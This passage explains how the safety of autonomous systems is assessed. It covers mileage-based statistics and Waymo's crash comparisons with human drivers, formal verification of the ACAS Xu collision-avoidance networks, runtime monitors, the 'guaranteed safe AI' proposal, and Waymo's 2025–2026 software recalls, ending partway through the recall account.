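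Two papers from 1993 made this argument about software in general. Butler and Finelli showed that testing could not measure failure rates as low as life-critical software requires. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An assessor who knows only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing gives it only an even chance of running for another *t* hours. So an assessor who wants to be 99% sure about the next 1,000 hours needs to have seen 99,000 hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini did not think that other evidence, such as good development practice, could replace the missing test hours for the most demanding targets.

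Showing that a robotaxi fleet is as safe as human drivers takes far fewer hours than showing that an aircraft meets the aviation limit, because road deaths are more frequent than that limit allows. At 25 miles per hour, human driving results in one death per 3.7 million hours, a rate about 270 times the aviation limit.

### Counting what engineers already believe

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it is driven on public roads. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete *prior distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate. Nobody can justify every detail of such a distribution, and when a fleet has few or no deaths, the invented details largely determine the result.

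Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which needs much less input from the assessor. The assessor states a confidence *θ* that the death rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal *ε*, and a minimum rate that no car could go below, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. Of the many prior distributions that fit these statements, the method finds the one that gives the least confidence that the death rate is within the required limit *p*, so the assessor can't gain confidence from assumptions that nobody has defended.

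For a fleet without deaths, the worst case is easy to describe. The whole of *θ* sits exactly at the goal *ε*, and the rest sits just above the limit *p*, where the car is unacceptable but hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* miles, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Suppose the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, the limit is the human death rate, and the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car achieves the goal. The starting odds are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the miles driven have to provide a likelihood ratio of 19/9, or about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs about 273 million miles, very close to the RAND figure. One who starts at 10% needs a likelihood ratio of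 171, which takes 476 million miles.

The reduction in required miles comes entirely from the initial 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people, so that confidence needs justification. Zhao and colleagues point to separate safety systems that can bring the car to a safe stop without using machine learning. Engineers can verify these systems by conventional methods, and could check how often similarly verified systems later turned out to have faults. This seems to provide reasonable grounds for some confidence, but a safe stop can't prevent every fatal mistake, and 90% is a lot to claim for a car whose perception depends on neural networks.

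A death also increases the required mileage much more under this method. With one death, the same formula raises the requirement for human parity from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst prior now puts the assessor's 90% on cars that are almost perfect, which would be very unlikely to cause a death, so one death is strong evidence that the car is bad. However many miles the fleet drives, the method never supports a claim that the car is better than the engineering goal.

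### When failures come in clusters

All these calculations assume that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others. In a fleet, a storm or a faulty map can cause trouble for many cars within the same hour. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) therefore uses two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another.

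Suppose that after a mile with a failure, the next mile also has one nine times out of ten. Failures then come in runs averaging ten miles, and for the same overall failure rate, these runs start a tenth as often as single failures would. A tester would need about ten times as many failure-free miles to establish the same limit on the failure rate, or 2.75 billion instead of 275 million.

Salako and Zhao find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence may lose confidence as successful tests accumulate. This can happen because a machine whose failures all come in one enormous cluster will pass almost every test before the cluster begins. A long clean record never rules out such a machine, but it gradually becomes evidence against a machine that is merely good, which should have failed once or twice by then. A few isolated failures can sometimes leave the assessor more confident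 than no failures would, because they suggest that failures don't cluster. Assuming that test outcomes are independent is harmless in some cases, and Salako and Zhao's results give the assessor a way to check whether a given case is one of them.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Up to March 2026, when the total stood at 220.6 million miles, the results were:

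| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

The results changed little over the next three months. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The figures include crashes regardless of fault.

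The human figures come from police reports and official estimates of traffic. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways. It also weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It then raises the human injury figure because American drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, while robotaxi companies have to report even small ones to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). This last adjustment is open to dispute, but without it the human rate would be about 2.66 and Waymo would still have 73% fewer injury crashes. The airbag comparison, which has no such correction, shows an 82% reduction.

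The improvement varies by type of crash. Up to March, Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 340 for human drivers. The gap was much smaller for rear-end collisions, 73 against 139, presumably because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind. Waymo's cars had eight head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 11, a difference Waymo found was not statistically significant.

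The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has made an independent comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports on 977 incidents involving driverless cars of several companies from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each incident if the car had been one without expensive sensors or a famous name. This excludes minor scrapes that human drivers don't report, but it depends on the researchers' judgement. At least two of the three had to agree on each case, and they discussed the rest.

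They could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies publish little or no mileage. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, puts the number of such crashes at 64. The preprint supports Waymo's general claim, but the results for single cities are surprisingly different:

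| City | Waymo: injury crashes up to March 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −72% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | −62% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Austin | −79% | +4% (small sample) |

San Francisco is Waymo's best city in one column and one of its worst in the other. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference. The studies also use different human benchmarks, which probably matters. Waymo weights its benchmark towards busy districts, which gives San Francisco's human drivers 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, three times the figure for Los Angeles. The IIHS used an average over the whole urban area. Both studies find that Waymo's cars crash less overall, but the exact percentage for any one city is not very reliable.

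### Objections to the benchmark

Some critics think the average human driver is too low a standard. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the complaint that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with a population that includes old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, the figures mostly show that automatic emergency braking works.

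Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on current traffic, as is usual for a new safety technology. It also says there is no public mileage data for sober, attentive drivers or for taxi drivers, so it can't calculate their crash rates in the same way. It has compared its cars with a model of an attentive driver, and a study with the insurer Swiss Re compares its injury and damage claims with those of people driving the latest cars. Waymo's answer is good for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, but less helpful to a sober person with a new car who is deciding whether to take one.

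Waymo is right to reject Infobae's further claim that 271 million miles are too few to compare directly with the 3 trillion that Americans drive each year, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller sample. In Waymo's example, with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million robotaxi miles, enlarging the human sample beyond 100 million miles hardly narrows the range of error.

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo's cars often drive without passengers. This lowers the injury count without making the driving any better. However, airbag deployments, which depend much less on who is on board, fell by the same 82%. Waymo also admits that it can't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. Its results could look better or worse than they should, depending on when its cars drive.

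Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, thinks that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae. Waymo does publish rates for minor collisions, and it lists the federal report number of each crash so that other researchers can check its work. But these rates do not include robotaxis that stop and block a junction without crashing.

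In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the cars are safer "on a limited scale" and criticises the federal data-collection system. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. They would like NHTSA to collect mileage from every company, which would at least allow the same comparison for Waymo's competitors.

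### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and the evidence for the two combined is strong. A reduction of 94%, or 47 crashes, means that its cars had about three such crashes up to March 2026, where human drivers would have had 50 over the same distance. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the long-run average for that distance is unlikely to exceed nine.

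We can't tell from these three crashes how deaths alone changed. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports up to December 2024. With about 50 million miles driven, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the national human rate. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Nobody blames the Waymo, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count this as a fatal crash.

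At the national rate, about three people would die in 271.3 million miles. A fleet no better than human drivers would have one death or none about 20% of the time, so a record with a single death would not be enough to show that the fleet is safer than human drivers. Clubic also notes that Waymo has driven too few miles for its statistics to treat fatal crashes separately. The national rate is only a rough benchmark because it includes motorways, country roads and motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as the average.

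Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since a slightly faster collision can turn a serious injury into a death. If deaths had fallen in the same proportion as serious injuries, human drivers would have about 17 deaths for each one involving a Waymo. But this inference relies on how crashes usually work, and a software fault could cause a rare kind of crash that is nearly always fatal and hardly affects the number of injuries.

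### A new release and a new city

Waymo accumulated its 271 million miles over several years, during which it changed both its software and its cars. Strictly speaking, each software release is a new machine, and the miles driven by earlier releases don't count toward its record. If one release stayed in use for six weeks and covered 24 million miles, human drivers would have about 94 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo, at its usual rate, would have 17. Engineers could therefore soon see whether the release was much worse than its predecessors. But even if nobody died, the upper limit on the release's death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, over 11 times the human rate, so the company could never show that a release was safe against fatal crashes before replacing it.

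Some of the old evidence must carry over, and Zhao and colleagues calculate how much. Their assessor has 90% initial confidence in the old version, as in the earlier example, and the old version has driven the necessary 69 million miles without a death. The assessor must now say how probable it is that the new version is no worse. The answer determines how many more miles without a death the new version needs to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers:

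| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of 1% accounts for 19 million miles because the method again assumes the worst case, assigning that 1% to the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is just worse than a human driver. The old version's miles are not evidence against this possibility, because an almost perfect car would also have driven them without a death. At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor had strong reasons to trust the old design but has only a comparison to support the new one. Very long experience with the old version can even increase the number of miles required, since it makes it more plausible that the old version was almost perfect.

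Bev Littlewood and others published a similar analysis in 2020 for a system that replaces an older one or moves to a new environment. According to Salako and Zhao's summary, a good record can support claims about the new situation if there is evidence that the system is no more likely to fail there. That evidence is hard to obtain. A developer can replay old drives in a simulator and compare the two versions, but the new version can do better on average and still make new mistakes, as Bloomfield and colleagues' retrained network did. Some developers also cite a fall in how often human supervisors have to take over from the software. Zhao and colleagues consider this trend useful for planning but not for safety claims.

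The same table applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, with "the new city is no more dangerous for it" in place of "the new version is no worse". Early results from a new city provide little evidence about severe crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer injury crashes over 5.4 million miles than human drivers would have had, a statistically significant difference. They had no serious or fatal crashes, so the published table lists a 100% reduction. But human drivers would be expected to have only 1.2 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have had a 30% chance of having none. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quotes, finds the consistency across cities reassuring. That is reasonable for injury crashes in warm cities with detailed maps, but none of the five cities gets much snow.

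### Rare situations behind a good average

A fleet can have a low average death rate even if every car in it has the same lethal fault. Suppose a situation occurs once in 500 million miles, and the software's response always kills someone. This adds 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a fifth of the human rate, so the fleet could still be much safer than human drivers overall. The fleet would have a 58% chance of driving 271 million miles without meeting the situation. At 4 million miles a week, the fault would kill someone about once every two and a half years, or about every three months if the fleet grew tenfold.

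Teoh and colleagues mention a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. In the statistics, this is one injury crash in many millions of miles. The NTSB still opened an investigation, which makes sense if the crash might point to a design fault. Waymo also had to recall its cars in 2025 and 2026, even though its average safety record had not worsened.

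Driving more miles is a slow way to find faults that appear only in rare situations. If engineers suspect that the software mishandles a situation that occurs once in 500 million miles, they can stage it on a test track or in a simulator the same week. They still depend on the fleet's mileage to find situations that nobody has thought of.

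## Proving a controller safe for every copy: the ACAS Xu networks

Engineers on a test track can stage only the situations they think of. A mathematical proof can cover every situation within a stated range, and it holds for every machine that runs the same program. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, 45 small neural networks that steer drones away from other aircraft. In 2017, researchers proved many properties of these networks. In 2022, two others showed that the networks can still steer a drone into another aircraft's path.

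### A two-gigabyte table and 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It monitors a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and chooses one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the drone's heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The developers precomputed the best advisory for a huge number of situations and stored the results in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

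Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype with 45 networks that fit into 3 megabytes, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height. Each network has 300 units in six layers. It uses the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft to score each advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

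*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that networks of this kind did as well as the table in simulations. Engineers can check every entry in a table because the number of entries is finite, but a network also gives an answer for every point between those entries. Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they consider insufficient for a network.

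### Proofs and test flights

After training, each ACAS Xu network is a fixed formula that turns five numbers into five scores, so a proof about it covers every faithful copy, as with any other program. Test flights provide evidence only for the inputs that occurred in them.

A very small network shows how much testing can miss. The units in the ACAS Xu networks are *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Suppose that a network has one input *x*, between 0 and 1, and three such units:

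*y* = 1000 max(0, *x* − 0.5) − 2000 max(0, *x* − 0.501) + 1000 max(0, *x* − 0.502).

Suppose also that any output above 0.5 is dangerous. A tester who tries every multiple of 0.01 from 0 to 1 gets *y* = 0 all 101 times, but at *x* = 0.501 the output is 1. The dangerous inputs occupy a thousandth of the range, so a random test has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting them. If a network had five inputs and the dangerous region occupied a thousandth of the range of each, the chance would be one in 10¹⁵, and 1.5 million random simulations would almost certainly miss it.

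### A proof by hand

To check a property, engineers write it as a range of inputs and a forbidden output, then search for an input in the range that produces that output. Any such input is a counterexample, which they can confirm by running the network. They prove the property by showing that no such input exists.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network like this one, which has one input and two units:

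*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

Let *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let the forbidden output be *y* ≥ 1.5. The quickest approach is to calculate bounds. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't rule out 1.5, because it ignores the fact that the two units can't both output 1 for the same *x*. The next step is to consider separately whether each unit is on (passing its input through) or off (giving 0):

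| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Possible *x* | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | *x* | 1 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −*x* | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

The output never exceeds 1, so the property holds for all infinitely many inputs. The same procedure finds the fault in the three-unit network. If only its first unit is on, *x* must lie between 0.5 and 0.501. The output is then 1000(*x* − 0.5), which reaches 1 at *x* = 0.501.

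A computer needs the on/off choices as numbers. If a unit receives *z* and outputs *h*, engineers can add a variable *b* that is 1 for on and 0 for off, choose a number *M* larger than any value in the network, and require

*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z*, *h* ≤ *Mb*, *h* ≤ *z* + *M*(1 − *b*).

These constraints force *h* = *z* when *b* = 1 and *h* = 0 when *b* = 0. Once every *b* has a value, only linear constraints remain, and a standard algorithm called the simplex method can find a solution or show that none exists.

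The difficulty is the number of on/off combinations. Two units have four, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of the choices between "on" and "off" by postponing them. It lets a unit's output be inconsistent with its input for a while, then corrects it, and tries the two states separately only if it has to correct the same unit five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on each unit. Often, after it had tried both states for about 10% of the units, the bounds determined the state of all the others.

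### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on only one:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
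| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| Six properties of single networks | 1 each | 4 proved, 1 refuted, 1 unfinished | 5 to 50 hours each, where finished |

Altogether, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 cases, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. One refutation exposed a real mistake. If the aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network was supposed to repeat that advisory or declare the drone clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, contradicting the table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy there, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

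### The verification competition

Researchers have compared their verification programs in a yearly competition since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The next year's report lists 13 programs (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Three of them settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and refuting 47.

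This speed matters for a fleet because retraining a network invalidates the proofs about it. Rechecking all 186 properties at 116 seconds each takes at most six hours, whereas collecting mileage evidence about a new robotaxi release takes months or years.

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Like the proof by hand, it first calculates bounds and splits the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. It proved all 194 properties in a set of networks for databases and video streaming, the largest of which has 37 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. On two image classifiers with fewer than 4 million parameters each, α,β-CROWN settled only 80% of the questions within the time limit.

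The verification programs can have bugs too. An AI coding tool, Claude Code, wrote most of the second-placed program, Vibecheck, over two months. Another program gave 955 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples, which its author blames partly on a last-minute bug. The organisers can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to detect because somebody has to find an input that contradicts it. The competition therefore includes some questions with known answers, and the organisers eventually want the programs to produce proofs that other software can check. Manufacturers should want this too, because a false proof would clear every copy of a faulty network.

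### Near-collisions despite the proofs

Katz and colleagues proved properties of single advisories, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of advisories and on how the drone moves after each one. Bak and Tran included this motion in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeys every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

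They worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. For each one, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, given what the networks would have advised there, then a second before that, and so on. If they got back to a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the networks had failed to prevent that near-collision. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks. They then replayed any failure with the unrounded system.

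Bak and Tran usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one, a faster aircraft was coming up behind the drone. The drone was already moving out of the way when the networks turned it back into the aircraft's path. They did prove the rounded system safe if the drone flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. At a slightly lower speed, 964 feet per second, they found another near-collision in the original system.

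Simulations would have revealed that something was wrong, but not how far the problem extended. In encounters at a constant height, 1.5 million random simulations produced 17 near-collisions on average. When the aircraft were climbing or descending towards each other, the same number of simulations produced an average of 0.07. In 150 million simulations of that second kind, no near-collision involved a drone flying faster than 343 feet per second, so an engineer might have concluded that faster drones were safe.

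Other researchers have proved simpler systems safe with the vehicle's motion included. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proves this for two systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, although Bak and Tran note that one of the proofs fixed the speeds of both aircraft. The 2026 competition included 80 questions about whether a controller keeps a small drone stable. Two programs answered them all, proving 68 properties and refuting 12. But the benchmark's designers represented the drone's motion with another neural network, so the proofs apply to a real drone only to the extent that this network models its motion accurately.

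### What the proofs leave out

A proof is only as useful as the property it proves. Reluplex's second property was too strict. Engineers later judged the behaviour behind its 35 refutations acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away.

Other properties are true but have little bearing on safety. The property about an approaching intruder covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds, the aircraft would meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the drone sideways by only about 20 feet in that time, so it is sensible to check that the network never outputs "clear of conflict", but this would hardly help the drone.

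Computer arithmetic also differs from the mathematics in the proof. Most computers calculate (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001 but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. Two chips that add a network's numbers in different orders may therefore produce slightly different scores, and may choose different advisories when two are almost tied. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee a correct result. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving that the network avoids the forbidden output by more than the largest possible rounding error. One competition program, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. A manufacturer that changes the chip in later machines still has to check that the proof applies to those machines.

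These proofs do not cover the sensors. If a faulty sensor reports that an intruder 1,500 feet away is 15,000 feet away, the network may correctly apply the rule for a distant aircraft. MCAS on the 737 MAX likewise responded as designed to a false angle-of-attack reading.

Cameras create a more basic problem. The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write "an intruder straight ahead" as five ranges of numbers. Nobody knows how to write "a pedestrian" as a range of brightness for each pixel, because pedestrians differ in clothing, posture, distance and lighting. Most image properties in the competition instead start from one photograph and allow each pixel to change slightly. One network classifies 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that for 66% of the images the answer stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of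 255. This proof is useful against small disturbances but does not cover a pedestrian in a different coat. Another benchmark covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

A partial solution is to use a second network to describe the images. In one benchmark, this network generates a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether the main network estimates that distance correctly. People can understand this property, but the proof covers only the scenes that the second network can generate.

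### Runtime monitors

Learned robot controllers can have billions of parameters and use cameras, which makes them far too complex for these methods. For such a controller, engineers can add a *runtime monitor*, a simpler and separately checked component that overrides the main controller when the robot is about to break a limit. Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres per second, brakes at 4 metres per second squared and needs 0.1 seconds to react. It travels 0.2 metres before braking and 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres while braking. A monitor that triggers a stop whenever an obstacle ahead comes within 0.7 metres will prevent the robot from hitting anything stationary. Engineers can verify this rule without knowing anything about the controller, and the proof remains valid after the manufacturer retrains it.

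The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. It overrides a human pilot, who also can't be proved safe. The monitor, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona.

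*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a related system for ACAS Xu that divides the possible situations into boxes. For each box, a verification program checks whether the network's advisories agree with the original table. The drone can then use the network where they agree and the table elsewhere. This approach is only as safe as the table, and it saves less memory if many boxes need the table. In the paper's tests on a system for avoiding collisions by climbing or descending, the table made up most of the combined system. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compresses the table into a branching diagram of simple choices instead of a neural network.

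A monitor needs reliable sensors and a safe action to fall back on. A slow robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. A monitor is easier to verify than a large network, but it needs at least as much scrutiny, because the whole class shares any mistake in it.

### The proposal for "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes giving such systems a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification in that model. In Bak and Tran's work, the world model is the equations for the motion of two aircraft, the specification is that they stay at least 500 feet apart, and the verifier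 is the backward search.

Their results support the proposal, because the search found failures that 150 million simulations had missed. The proposal doesn't require a perfect description of the world. The model can leave out whatever is irrelevant to the specification, and where its designers are uncertain, they can allow for more than is likely to happen. The guarantee may also be probabilistic.

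The objection is that ACAS Xu was an unusually easy problem. It involved two aircraft, five numerical inputs and a clear definition of failure, yet Bak and Tran still had to assume perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns. A city street is full of people whose behaviour nobody can write down as equations, and allowing for everything they might do can make the guarantee useless. Suppose a pedestrian on the kerb could step in front of a car within half a second. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 3.5 metres per second (about 13 kilometres per hour) or less. To guarantee that it never hits anyone, it would have to pass every pedestrian that slowly. If its designers instead assume that pedestrians usually stay on the kerb, the guarantee depends on how often they do, which can only be learned by observing real streets.

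Both sides can agree that proofs work for narrow tasks with measurable inputs. They disagree about whether anyone can build a good enough world model for a machine that works among people. The proposal's supporters could make their case much stronger by producing a guarantee for one such machine and then showing that its accident rate in service stays within the promised limit.

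## Repairing a whole fleet: Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Nobody has yet proved a car safe to drive among people, so robotaxi companies discover some design faults only after their fleets are in service. Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, all because of how its driving system behaved. The company could install new software in thousands of cars in about two weeks, but showing that the software had fixed the fault was much harder. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after one repair, and drove into closed freeway lanes again after another.

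### How a US recall works

A recall begins when a manufacturer decides that its product has a safety defect. The manufacturer then has five working days to send a defect report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In the report, it identifies the affected products, describes the defect and the danger, explains how it found out, and sets out a free remedy. Normally the manufacturer also writes to every owner. It then has to send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter to Waymo.

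Companies often call their recalls voluntary, which means only that NHTSA didn't order them. The law still requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect once it has decided that one exists. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative. It usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and may go on to a fuller engineering analysis. If it doubts that an earlier recall covered the right vehicles or fixed the defect, it opens a *recall query*.

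In each report, the manufacturer estimates the percentage of recalled products that have the defect. A manufacturer that recalls 10,000 cars to find 200 with a supplier's bad bolts would enter 2%. Waymo entered 100% in its reports on school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones, as expected for a design fault, although the freeway report describes only 13 incidents among 3,871 driving systems.

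No car has to go back to a workshop, and Waymo has no other owners to notify because it owns the whole fleet. The company has said that a software recall announces a plan to fix a problem and doesn't take cars off the road, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. While its engineers work on the software, Waymo can narrow the cars' operating domain, for instance by keeping them off certain roads.

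### Thirteen cars in freeway construction zones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of the freeway defect. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a freeway ramp closure and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars detect and respond to closures.

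By 18 May the cars were driving on freeways again, and that day seven of them drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The April measures may have helped with planned closures that Waymo could look up in advance, but they did not stop these cars from driving past the cones.

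A passenger, Elliot Slade, described one such trip in May to CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). He and his fiancée were going home to San Francisco when the car sped up in a construction zone with police behind it. It eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential area.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. It had no permanent remedy when it first reported the defect, so the restriction served as a temporary one. On 16 June it began installing new software that was better at recognising freeway construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. The software also slowed the car whenever it might be in such a zone and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned construction zones more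 reliably and to let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

All driverless cars had the update by 29 June. The report says that Waymo "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, but SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) says that Waymo announced the return of freeway rides on 30 July, first in Phoenix and within days in the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Neither source explains the gap, but the dates can both be right if the cars drove on freeways without paying passengers for the five weeks in between.

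### Eleven more entries in the autumn

After the repair, the cars soon entered closed lanes again. Waymo's next report, summarised in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. According to Waymo, none caused a collision or an injury.

The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles the next day. The officers were conducting a traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that somebody can clear debris or a crash ahead. Hogan had never heard of a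 traffic break before moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police when he first encountered one.

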